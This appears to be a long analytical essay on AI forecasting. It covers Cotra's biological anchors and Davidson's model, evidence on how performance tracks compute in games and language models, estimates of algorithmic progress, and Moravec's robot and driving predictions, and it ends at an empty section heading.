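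Cotra underestimated algorithmic progress for two reasons. The main paper she relied on found that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She chose a slower rate because researchers can aim directly at a simple benchmark but not at transformative AI, and that adjustment accounts for roughly a third of the shortfall. The rest came from the paper's estimate, which was itself too low. Alexander attributes this to the task the paper measured, since later work found much slower progress on easy problems than on hard ones.

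The threefold rate is uncertain. Crox notes that Epoch AI had few data points for it and could not fully separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better training data. Some of the measured gains may also come from tuning that works for one model but does not carry over to the next.

### How the date became 2030

Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 when it uses the measured growth rates, but *Takeoff speeds update* describes a second change in addition to growth.

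| Change to Davidson's model | Year in which AI can do all economic tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Measured growth rates | late 2034 |
| Lower training requirement | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |
| Both, averaged over three scenarios | 2030 |

The second change cut the effective compute required from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, a factor of 5,000. Crox estimated that the best systems of late 2024 had used about 10^27 FLOP of effective compute and could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. On Davidson's curve, going from 2.5% to 100% takes about 200,000 times as much effective compute. Crox calls this change the more debatable of the two, and says the share of tasks is hard to ground in data and could be anywhere from 1% to 10%.

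The size of the remaining gap matters more. In his conservative scenario, the gap is a hundred times larger, growth slows sharply, and the date moves to 2035.

The lower requirement is based on what existing AI systems could do, extended along a curve that Davidson had partly guessed, and uses almost nothing about the brain. Without the lower requirement, better growth figures account for only about half of the move from 2040 to 2030, so it would be wrong to say that the biological anchors were right except for their growth rate.

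Cotra's own anchors can be tested more directly. The next table starts from 10^23 FLOP in 2020, about the compute used to train GPT-3, with effective compute growing at a constant rate.

| Anchor | Year reached at 3.6-fold growth | Year reached at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2039 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2041 | 2031 |
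| Long horizon | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 2052 | 2037 |

The dates in the middle column are earlier than Cotra's because she expected growth to slow once budgets became very large. The right-hand column has the same problem, because Crox expected training compute to keep growing at its recent pace only until about 2030, after which the data centres would cost each leading company hundreds of billions of dollars.

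Still, the medium-horizon anchor gives 2031, close to the date that people now find plausible, even without Davidson's curve. Faster growth also makes the choice of anchor less important. The dates span 23 years in the middle column and 12 in the last.

The lifetime anchor has already been tested. If algorithms improved threefold a year after 2020, the 5 × 10^26 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates was used to train Grok 4 in 2025 was equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods, ten times the anchor's median. Yet the economy is not growing by 30% a year. Cotra allowed for a long tail of higher requirements, so this does not completely refute the anchor, but it supports her decision to give it little weight.

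Alexander believes that the short-horizon anchor has failed too, because AI systems have long since passed tasks that take a person seconds. He cites METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. But METR measures task length, while Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience behind each data point in training. A model can learn mostly from short pieces of text and still do work that takes hours, a possibility Cotra listed. No training run has yet reached 10^31 FLOP in 2020 terms, so her short-horizon anchor could still prove correct.

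### Whether the repair vindicates the method

Alexander calls the model's history encouraging for forecasters, since correcting one or two numbers gives an answer that would have looked remarkably far-sighted in 2020. A reply on LessWrong disputes this, though it concedes that multiplying rough guesses often works. Five guesses that are each wrong by a factor of two usually produce a total error of about a factor of five, because some of the errors cancel. But the reply argues that this holds only if every guess is roughly right. If one of the quantities is unrelated to the outcome, the product is too, and averaging it with other estimates only hides the problem. The reply takes the nematodes as a sign that Cotra's way of generating estimates was no longer connected to the subject, and doubts the more ordinary anchors for the same reason.

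That goes too far, because an absurd anchor with a weight of 10% does not make the calculation for a brain-sized network absurd, and anyone can rerun the model without it. The better point in the reply is about new methods. Since 2024 developers have made models more capable by letting them compute for longer before they answer. According to the reply, GPT-5 used at most about ten times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Cotra's model counts only the operations used in training, so it leaves out gains of this kind.

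Alexander acknowledges the change but considers it too small to be the new paradigm Yudkowsky had in mind. One commenter on the reply agreed, arguing that running a model for a long time soon costs more than hiring a person. The change probably counts as a partial success for Yudkowsky. The method was new and important, but it works on networks that developers had already trained at great expense, as Cotra expected.

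Both sides also judge the forecasts too early. The reply declares Yudkowsky right and Cotra wrong, and Alexander says that 2030 "matches the current vibes". But transformative AI has not arrived, so both can only show that a forecast agrees with present opinion. That opinion could be wrong again, and forecasters who already knew it could easily see which inputs to correct to match it.

Cotra correctly predicted that developers would spend vastly more on training and that AI would improve a great deal as they did so, but she was much too confident about the rest. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, noticed this two years after the report, and Alexander agrees with him. Cotra had used single fixed values for the rates of improvement in hardware and algorithms. If she had let algorithmic progress range from 30% to 200% a year, the medium-horizon anchor alone would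 have covered the early 2030s to the 2040s.

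## How closely performance has followed computing power in games, vision and language

Moravec claimed that AI improves at the pace of its hardware. His claim and the newer forecasts based on training compute both assume that more computing power brings a regular improvement in performance. Researchers now have enough records of programs and the computers they ran on to check this assumption.

### What would count as tracking

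Performance tracks computing power if every tenfold increase in computing power brings the same improvement. For forecasting, the relation must also predict the performance of systems outside the data that researchers used to find it. It should also hold among systems built around the same time with similar data and methods, because otherwise some other change may have caused the improvement.

Two rising curves prove little on their own. Suppose chess programs gain 37.6 rating points a year while the computing power they use grows by 38% a year, or 0.14 orders of magnitude. Anyone who plots one against the other gets a nearly straight line with a slope of

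37.6 / 0.14 ≈ 270 points for each tenfold increase

The plot would look the same whether the whole gain came from faster computers or from programmers learning more about chess every year. Separating these explanations requires cases in which computing power and chess knowledge did not rise together, such as an old program running on a new computer.

### Chess, Go and three technical fields

These chess figures come from Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, who collected records from five fields. In each field they fitted a line of the form

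performance = *a* + *b* × log10(computing power)

The table's third column gives the gain for each tenfold increase in computing power, and the fourth gives the share of the variation in performance that the line accounts for. Elo points are the usual measure of playing strength. A player rated 242 points above an opponent scores about 80% against them.

| Field | Data points | Gain per tenfold increase | Variation accounted for | Gain implied by the two time trends |
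|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% | 270 |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% | 290 |
| US three-day temperature forecasts | 22 | 0.33 °F less error | 94% | 0.35 |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | |
| Oil drilling by BP | 33 | 43 percentage points | 85%, after removing the time trend | |

The last column is the yearly gain in performance divided by the yearly growth in computing power, as in the chess example. For chess, Go and weather, this ratio is within about 20% of the fitted slope. These fits are therefore weak evidence for anything except that both quantities rose.

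Other things improved along with computing power. Weather forecasts depend on satellites, buoys and aircraft as well as on supercomputers. Two of the five protein-folding systems, AlphaFold 1 and AlphaFold 2, also introduced new methods. In chess, Thompson and colleagues measured computing power as positions examined per second, which a programmer can raise by writing faster code.

Only the oil regression takes the date into account, and its estimated effects are strangely large for a success rate, which can only lie between 0 and 100%. BP's computing power grew about 200,000-fold in 21 years. At 43 percentage points per tenfold increase, this should have raised the share of successful wells by about 230 points. According to the same analysis, oil also became harder to find, which lowered the share by 14 points a year, or about 290 points in total. Opposing effects this large suggest that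 computing power rose too steadily with the date for the regression to separate them. BP was also the only one of four companies whose data Thompson and colleagues considered usable.

Thompson and colleagues base their causal argument mainly on experiments by engineers. A weather agency, for example, can let a forecast run for two hours instead of one and see whether it improves. They add that the owners of these systems were unlikely to have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on computers that made no difference. These are good reasons to believe that computing power helps, but they do not establish how much of the past improvement it caused. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their figure for computing power includes the changes in algorithms needed to use it.

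Earlier work attributed a smaller share of progress to hardware. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found that better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100% as much as better hardware, which puts hardware's share of the combined gain between half and two thirds. AI Impacts lists the domains as chess, Go, factoring large numbers, machine learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. Grace warned that the data were often noisy.

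Algorithms also improve less steadily than chips. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021) reports that in the 1970s researchers improved 34% of the algorithm families then known, and that the rate fell in later decades. One possible reason is that some algorithms had already reached their theoretical limit.

Chess offers a more direct way to separate hardware from software, because old programs still run. Thompson and colleagues cite a study finding that a modern program on a 100-megahertz personal computer from 1994 would have played at Garry Kasparov's level. That processor runs at about 100 MIPS at most, whereas by Moravec's calculation an ordinary computer would have needed about 3 million MIPS to keep up with Deep Blue. By this comparison, better programs reduced the computing power needed to play at that level by a factor of about 30,000. They also cite work showing that old programs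 play much better on modern computers, so hardware mattered as well.

*How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* proposes a fuller test, which would run Fritz, the program that won the 1995 computer championship, and a modern program on both old and new hardware. If the modern program gained more from the faster hardware than Fritz did, some of what looks like progress in software would be adaptation to better hardware.

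### Scaling laws for neural networks

Neural networks allow a cleaner test than chess programs, because a developer can train the same kind of network at many sizes. A scaling law is a curve fitted to the results. *Algorithmic progress in language models* starts from a well-known one by Hoffmann and colleagues:

*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

*L* is the loss, which measures how badly a language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). *N* is the number of parameters, and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. *E* is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became, because text is partly unpredictable. The other symbols are constants that researchers fit to the results.

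Training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations. If a developer divides compute well between a larger model and more data, each tenfold increase in compute removes a fixed percentage of the avoidable loss, the part above *E*. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimated *E* at 1.9 and found that avoidable loss was proportional to compute raised to the power of -0.093. At that rate, ten times the compute leaves 10^-0.093, or 81%, of the avoidable loss. The table applies this to a model that starts with an avoidable loss of 1.

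| Training compute | Avoidable loss | Total loss | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.90 | 5.5% |
| 10 | 0.81 | 2.71 | 6.7% |
| 100 | 0.65 | 2.55 | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.53 | 2.43 | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.42 | 2.32 | 9.8% |

The first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.19 and the fourth by 0.10, although the fourth takes a thousand times as much compute. These returns also depend heavily on the exponent. With an exponent of 0.093, halving the avoidable loss takes about 1,700 times the compute. Hoffmann and colleagues, who used different data and divided text into tokens differently, found an exponent of 0.154, which reduces this to 90 times. Loss falls regularly with compute within one set of experiments, but the exponent does not carry over to another.

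Loss does not measure what a model can do, so researchers also compare compute with test scores. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* uses the scores of eight Llama 3 language models to predict how much better OpenAI's GPT-4.5 should be than GPT-4, given ten times the compute for pre-training (the main stage, in which a model learns to predict text). Meta released the Llama models, which have between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, within eight months, so their methods probably differed little. GPT-4.5 did about as well as predicted or slightly better. This is good evidence for the scaling trend, particularly because GPT-4.5 came from a different company, but it is only one model.

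### Regressions across hundreds of models

The most thorough attempt to control for date and method is by Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their training compute and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. For each model they estimated

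ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = constant + 0.79 × log10(compute) + period + developer + remainder

where *y* is the score after a correction for guessing. The left-hand side, called the log-odds, allows for the fact that a score cannot exceed 100%. With ten times the compute, a model that scored 50% would score about 69%, and one that scored 85% would score about 93%. The period term captures progress that all developers share, and the developer term captures any lasting advantage of one company.

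Compute remained a strong predictor after these controls, but it accounted for only 32% of the variation among all 809 models. Differences between developers accounted for 14%, and 47% remained unexplained. Even among models from the same developer, after allowing for their dates, those at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. Training compute alone therefore gives only a rough estimate of a model's score.

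Compute mattered much more for the highest-scoring models of each period. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of these models' performance to scale. From Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, compute rose about 5,000-fold and log-odds rose by 2.5. The fitted slope predicts a rise of 2.9 from compute alone.

That result depends on two uncertain inputs, the compute used for GPT-4.5 and the slope. OpenAI has not published the compute figure, so Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) suggests that GPT-4.5 cost slightly less to train than Grok 4. The slope was 0.47 among the larger models of major developers and 1.10 among their smaller models.

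| GPT-4.5's compute | Slope | Rise in log-odds from compute | Share of the actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^27 FLOP | 0.79 | 2.9 | more than all |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (as Grok 4) | 0.79 | 2.2 | 88% |
| 4 × 10^27 FLOP | 0.47 | 1.7 | 69% |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (as Grok 4) | 0.47 | 1.3 | 52% |

The lower slope may be an underestimate, since errors in estimated compute tend to flatten a fitted line. When Mertens and colleagues excluded all models with outside estimates of compute, scale was still the largest contributor at the frontier. Compute therefore probably accounts for at least half of the gain up to GPT-4.5, but the data don't support a figure as precise as 80 to 90%.

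They also left out ten reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because they had no figures for the compute these models use while answering. When these models were included, frontier progress appeared to depend less on training compute, though training compute was still the largest factor. The omission is a serious gap because reasoning models were already among the most capable by the end of the period the data cover.

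### GPT-5 and the reasoning models

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was better than GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, but Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5.

The main reason was a change in post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. Developers had usually used about a hundredth as much compute for post-training as for pre-training. In 2024 they found ways to use more post-training compute to teach models to reason. Epoch AI estimates that these methods gave the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a developer who had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now get the same result for $22 million. OpenAI could have applied the methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the data and the compute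 for experiments.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on one capability scale by combining their 1,324 scores on 38 tests. The first GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting scores 2.65. Within three families of Llama models, ten times the training compute added about 0.39 on average. That rate can be used to estimate how much of each later model's gain over GPT-4 came from additional training compute.

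| Model | Gain over GPT-4 | Compute relative to GPT-4 | Gain expected from compute | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.49 | about 10 times | 0.39 | 79% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning | 0.62 | at most 3 times | at most 0.18 | at most 30% |
| o3, high setting | 0.91 | at most 3 times | at most 0.18 | at most 20% |

The Llama families gave different slopes, so the first share could be anywhere from about 55 to 95%. But the contrast remains, because a steeper slope raises all three shares. Compute accounts for little of the improvement in reasoning models, but for most of it in GPT-4.5, a larger model trained in the established way, much as Mertens and colleagues found.

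Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models grew by 0.35 a year before April 2024 and 0.69 a year afterwards, almost twice as fast. Extending the trend in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year. Over roughly the same period, the training compute of the best-performing models, which was supposed to drive progress, grew more slowly than before.

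One can defend claim (b), that progress keeps pace with hardware, by counting computing power used outside the final training run. Reasoning models use more of it when they answer, and OpenAI also spent more on experiments. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's research compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 may have taken more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5. This is a reasonable defence of the general idea, but a forecaster who can choose which compute to count after seeing the results can fit almost any history. Anyone who had chosen training compute as the measure in advance would have expected GPT-5 to be worse than GPT-4.5.

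In September 2025, Epoch AI expected the exception to be short because compute for this kind of post-training was growing perhaps tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts with a hundredth of the pre-training compute would match it in eight months, and further growth would again require larger training runs.

### Measuring algorithmic progress

OpenAI measures algorithmic progress by how much less compute is needed to reach a fixed level of performance. In 2020 its researchers Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown retrained 15 published image classifiers. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* summarises their finding that matching AlexNet, the network that made deep learning famous in 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019. That is a factor of 1.7 a year, which Cotra used as the starting point for her estimate. Moore's law would have given a factor of 11 over the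 same seven years.

The amount of compute a newer method appears to save depends on the level of performance chosen for the comparison. An old method can reach an easy target with modest extra compute but might need an almost unlimited amount to reach a hard one, so the saving looks far larger on hard targets. A later study of computer vision by Erdil and Besiroglu, which Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses, estimated that the saving grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, with an 80% interval of 1.8 to 6.

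Estimates for language models vary much more. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) has the highest figures in the table below. The last row is a personal best guess from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, whose author warns that the guess might change from one day to the next.

| Source | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed |
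|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | about 2 times |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 times (1.5 to 64) |
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro, early 2023 to late 2024 | about 3.5 times |
| Ho and colleagues | 38 tests | 6 times (1 to 50) |
| MIRI | Catching up with existing models, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times |
| Epoch AI | All training | 10 times (2 to 50) |

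The yearly figure for Mertens and colleagues spreads their total of 7.5 times evenly over about 1.6 years, which fits their data badly. Their estimate had already reached 7.8 times in the middle period, from late 2023 to mid-2024, so they found no further shared progress after that.

### Why the estimates differ

Part of the spread comes from arithmetic. Ho and colleagues first estimated the slope, or how much capability rises with compute, in one family of models, then attributed the rest of the improvement to better methods. With the slope from Llama 2, they found that the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of 4 each year. The Llama 3.1 models gained about 40% less from additional compute, and using their slope raised the estimate to a factor of 20. The estimate is this sensitive because the slope appears in the exponent of the final calculation.

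Researchers also have few models to compare. GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. If the compute needed for the same performance kept falling at that rate, it would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, in a year, which Epoch AI cites as an example of an absurd result.

A more basic distinction is between matching an existing model and surpassing the best one. A developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the compute. Counting only the small model's training overstates the saving, because it omits the compute used to train the large model. Mertens and colleagues found that, among major developers, the smallest model that scored 15% on MMLU-Pro needed 50 times less compute at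 the end of their study period than at the beginning. With small developers included, the factor was about 8,000. Gains like these reduce the compute needed to reproduce existing abilities, but they are weak evidence of how quickly new ones will arrive.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources that put algorithmic improvement at about 3 to 4 times a year, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks because they may not measure the same thing. One concerns the compute needed for training, another is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the third comes from the prices of open models after subtracting the effect of cheaper hardware.

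Much of the improvement described as "algorithmic" may have come from better training data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026, describes an experiment that separated the effects of changes in model design from those of changes in training data between 2019 and 2025. The model designs ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the data from pages linked on Reddit to a much larger and more carefully filtered collection. Better data mattered more, though the post calls it naive to conclude that most AI progress in those years was simply better data engineering.

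### When algorithms and computing power depend on each other

All these studies try to divide progress between compute and methods, but growth in either can cause growth in the other. A better algorithm makes a large computer worth buying. In 2006 Go programmers adopted Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by playing out many possible continuations. Two years later, Thompson and colleagues report, the developers of MoGo were running the program on supercomputers. A plot of playing strength against computing power makes the whole gain appear to come from hardware, although the new method was the reason to use that hardware.

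Faster computers also help researchers find better algorithms. A comment on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that if computing had stayed expensive, most clever methods would never have appeared, because nobody could have afforded the trial and error. Moravec said something similar about his cart program in 1977. The argument also limits what the chess result from the 1994 computer can prove, since nobody in 1994 had the modern program, and its developers had much faster machines to test it on. Trial and error still takes a lot of computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments.

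Some methods also greatly reduce the compute needed only in large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by removing improvements from a modern language model one at a time. In small models, all the improvements they tested, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, together reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had estimated a total reduction by a factor of 22,000 from 2012 to 2023.

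They explain most of the gap by how the two designs scale. Their LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as their Transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one, and the difference kept growing. If the trend is extended to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023, switching to the Transformer cuts the compute needed by a factor of about 350. Dividing compute better between model size and data, which also matters more in large runs, cuts it by a further factor of 3.7. All the improvements together give a factor of 3,360, and these two changes account for 88% of that on a logarithmic scale.

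If this is right, a measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on which old method researchers choose for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues show this with a series of increasingly large Transformers that all use the same design. The models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, while their advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at a factor of two. The comparison with LSTMs therefore shows rapid algorithmic progress, even though nobody has invented anything new during the series.

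The evidence comes from small experiments. The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the factor of 350 is extrapolated over five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI finds the argument suggestive but not conclusive. It points out that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, and that better data explains this improvement more easily.

The question matters for forecasts that use effective compute, such as Davidson's. If most of the gain from algorithms appears only in larger training runs, slower growth in compute would slow algorithmic progress too, and a forecast that keeps algorithms improving threefold a year would be too optimistic. If the gain comes mainly from better data, developers could continue to improve their models for some time without larger runs.

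## Robot navigation and driving against Moravec's timetable

Moravec was mainly interested in robots, and from the 1970s onwards he repeatedly published predicted dates for their development. These dates combine a forecast of when a given sum would buy as much computing power as the brain has with a forecast of what robots would do once they had it. The two forecasts have fared very differently. Navigation and driving are the fairest test of the robot forecast because robots have progressed more in them than in any other physical task.

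### How the dates moved

In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) described how his predictions changed. In 1974 his target was a million MIPS, or 10^12 operations a second. He thought a project on the scale of Apollo could reach it in about ten years, for a few billion dollars, by linking a million of Intel's new single-chip computers. By the end of the decade he saw that no such project was coming, and he expected a supercomputer of that power in about 20 years if people worked as hard at it as the weapons laboratories did.

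In his 1976 essay, Moravec estimated the price of enough computing power to match a brain. He started from the LSI-11, a small computer that cost about $1,000 with extra memory and was somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10. A million of them would match a brain, at a cost of $1 billion. His records showed prices falling tenfold every five years, but they had fallen faster whenever a mass market opened, as with transistor radios, and he expected the same for microprocessors. He therefore assumed prices would fall by a factor of 100 in the first five years and 10 in the next five, which would bring the cost down to $1 million by 1986.

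That forecast was about 13 years too early. Moravec (1999) mentioned an Apple laptop in *Rise of the Robots* that cost $1,600 and ran at more than 500 MIPS. At that rate, a million MIPS cost about $3.2 million, or $1.1 million in 1976 money. Without the bonus for a mass market, his trend would have given 1991, still eight years early.

Moravec's forecasts were more accurate when he kept to the trend in computing prices. In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, Moravec (1978) calculated that 10,000 of the best scientific computers, at $10 million each, would match a brain. If prices fell ten-thousandfold in 20 years, the total cost would drop from $100 billion to $10 million by the end of the century. Prices did reach that level. In 1998 Moravec reported that supercomputers costing tens of millions of dollars could do a few million MIPS.

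By then, however, Moravec's target had become 100 million MIPS for $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s. In his 2004 account, he gave the date as about 2030.

Moravec wrote in *Rise of the Robots* (2008), an update of the 1999 article in Scientific American, that a typical personal computer was at least 10,000 times too weak and that closing the gap would take 20 or 30 years. His earlier paper *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000) had given the same 20 or 30 years for a millionfold gap. A factor of 10,000 is 13.3 doublings, which would take about 13 years at the yearly doubling he reported for the 1990s. Taking 20 or 30 years instead implies a doubling every 18 to 27 months. Grace noticed the longer wait and knew of no evidence that computing prices had started to fall more slowly.

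### When the hardware arrived

The table gives the approximate years in which different kinds of machine reached 10^14 operations a second, Moravec's estimate, and 10^15, the middle of Carlsmith's range.

| Machine | 10^14 operations a second | 10^15 operations a second |
|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer, 64-bit numbers | 2005 (Blue Gene/L) | 2008 (Roadrunner) |
| Data-centre chip, 16-bit numbers | 2017 (Nvidia V100) | 2022 (Nvidia H100) |
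| Graphics card for $1,000 to $2,000 | 2018 at 16 bits, 2025 at 32 bits | 2025, at 4 bits only |
| Computer in a car or robot | 2019 at 8 bits (Tesla) | 2025, at 4 bits only (Jetson Thor) |

In 1998 Moravec expected the supercomputers of 2008 to be more than powerful enough, and by his estimate they were. His forecast for cheap machines has also proved accurate. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card that went on sale in 2025 at a list price of $1,999 (about $1,025 in 1998 dollars), performs about 1.05 × 10^14 operations a second on ordinary 32-bit numbers.

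A graphics card is only part of a computer, and it reaches this speed only when it can do the same operation on many numbers at once. That suits vision and neural networks, but Moravec measured something different in the desktop computers of the 1990s.

The comparison is less certain for robots because it depends on the number format. Jetson Thor's headline 4-bit rating is about 20 times Moravec's brain estimate, but its 8-bit rating is only five times as high. With 32-bit numbers, it performs about 8 trillion operations a second, less than a tenth of the estimate. The 8-bit figure is probably the fairest for vision, since cameras usually record each pixel at about that precision and many networks run well at 8 bits.

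Moravec's 1998 forecast covered memory as well as speed. Cheap machines have reached his figure for the brain's speed but are far short of his figure for its memory. Thor has 128 gigabytes, about 1/800 of that figure, and the RTX 5090 has 32. Enough working memory to reach it would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. His memory figure was only a guess, so the shortfall may not matter much for building capable robots.

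### From the Stanford Cart to the highway

Around 1970 the Stanford Cart could follow a white line while a large computer controlled it by radio. By 1980 a better program let it map obstacles from stereoscopic pictures and steer around them. According to Moravec's *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, the cart took five hours to cover 30 metres. The computer ran at roughly 1 MIPS.

In 1995 Navlab V, a vehicle built at Carnegie Mellon, crossed the United States from Washington to San Diego and drove itself more than 95% of the way. According to Moravec's article in Scientific American, its computer was a 25-MIPS laptop, about as fast as an ordinary personal computer of the time, which he put at 30 MIPS. His 1998 paper had rated Navlab at 100 MIPS, so his own figures for the hardware differ by a factor of four.

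With 25 times the Cart's computing power, a robot doing the Cart's job would have covered about 150 metres an hour. Navlab V travelled at highway speed, about 600 times as fast, because its task was much easier. Its program reduced each picture to about a thousand points, tried several possible curves for the road, and kept the one that best lined up the lane markings and other features. It did not have to map unknown obstacles, and it only steered, while a person worked the accelerator and brakes.

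Ernst Dickmanns, an engineer at the Bundeswehr University in Munich, automated more of the driving. Also in 1995, his team's Mercedes drove from Munich to Odense in Denmark and back, controlling its own speed and changing lanes. A person took over for about 5% of the distance. The car's program predicted where lane markings and other cars would appear in the next picture and searched only small windows around those places. This saved a lot of computation, which McCarthy had suggested in 1976 a good program might do.

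Indoor robots followed computing power more closely, partly because their task changed less.

| Period | Computing power | What the robots did |
|---|---|---|
| About 1980 | 1 MIPS | Mapped a few obstacles, at 6 metres an hour |
| Early 1990s | 10 MIPS | Mapped corridors in two dimensions as they moved |
| Mid-1990s | 100 MIPS | Found their own way around offices, the best for days at a time |
| 2000 | 1,000 MIPS | Mapped a room in three dimensions, using about one camera view a second |
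| 2007 | 5,000 MIPS | Pulled loads through warehouses along routes they had been shown once |

This is some of the best evidence for claim (b), that progress keeps pace with hardware, but part of the gain came from programming. Three-dimensional maps contain about 1,000 times as much information as flat ones, and in 1992 Moravec's laboratory found ways to produce them with a hundredth of the computation. Without those methods, the 1,000-MIPS program of 2000 would have needed 100,000 MIPS. With computing power doubling every 12 to 18 months, the laboratory would have had to wait another seven to ten years for the hardware.

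The robots of the 1990s were also too unreliable to sell. Customers rejected machines that worked for a month and then wedged themselves in a corner or fell down the stairs, and Moravec concluded that a robot had to run for six months between failures. In 2000 he believed that techniques running on 1,000 MIPS would make robots that reliable. In 2008, after Seegrid, a company he had helped found, had sold its first dozen warehouse robots, he put the requirement at 10,000 MIPS. If the required computing power rises as hardware improves, a forecaster can't use it to predict when robots will be reliable enough.

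### The desert races of 2004 and 2005

DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, ran two races that come close to a natural experiment. Vehicles had to cross the Mojave desert with nobody on board and no remote control, following a list of coordinates that teams received shortly before the start. In March 2004, 15 vehicles set out on a course of about 140 miles. The best, Carnegie Mellon's Sandstorm, got stuck on an embankment after about seven miles. In October 2005, 23 vehicles started on a 132-mile course, and five finished.

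The races were 19 months apart. If computing power doubled every 12 to 18 months, computers in 2005 were two to three times as fast as computers at the same price in 2004. The longest distance driven grew about eighteenfold, and might have grown further on a longer course. Sandstorm finished second in 2005, which means that one team made much of the improvement with the same truck.

The comparison is less exact because the course had also changed, and the 2004 route had a hard mountain section near the start. But all but one of the 2005 entrants got further than Sandstorm had in 2004, and a somewhat easier route seems unlikely to explain all of that.

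Better programming helped Stanley, the Stanford car that won the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, avoid reacting to false obstacles. Its laser scanners measured the height of the ground ahead. If the computer slightly misjudged the car's tilt between one scan and the next, flat ground looked like a step, and the car would brake or swerve unnecessarily. Stanley's program estimated how quickly this error grew with the time between scans, and reported an obstacle only when the difference in height was too large for the error to explain. To tune the program, a person drove the car over safe ground, and the program treated everything that passed under the wheels as drivable.

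The lasers could reliably detect safe ground only a little over 20 metres ahead, which limited the car's speed. Stanley's program therefore sampled the colour of the ground the lasers had measured as safe and searched the camera image for the same colour further away. It updated the colours continually as the desert changed.

None of this required a new generation of computers. Teams also had 19 months to test their vehicles in the desert and correct faults. The races are strong evidence against a close, year-by-year version of claim (b), because performance changed enormously while the hardware hardly changed.

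Hardware still mattered over longer periods. Stanley carried six computers with Pentium M processors. If each ran at about 5,000 MIPS, like the processors Seegrid used soon afterwards, together they had about 1,200 times the power of Navlab V's laptop. Stanley's program would have been far too slow on the computers of 1995. Ten years of hardware progress made it possible to finish the course, and 19 months of work on programs and testing enabled five vehicles to do so.

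In 2007 DARPA moved the contest to a mock town, where several cars drove in traffic for half a day, according to Scientific American. Moravec had noted in 2000 that commercial mobile robots tended to use techniques about a decade after they first appeared in experiments. A similar lag from 2007 would put driverless taxis in about 2017. Waymo, which grew out of a Google project staffed by veterans of the races, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020.

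### Learned vision and robotaxis

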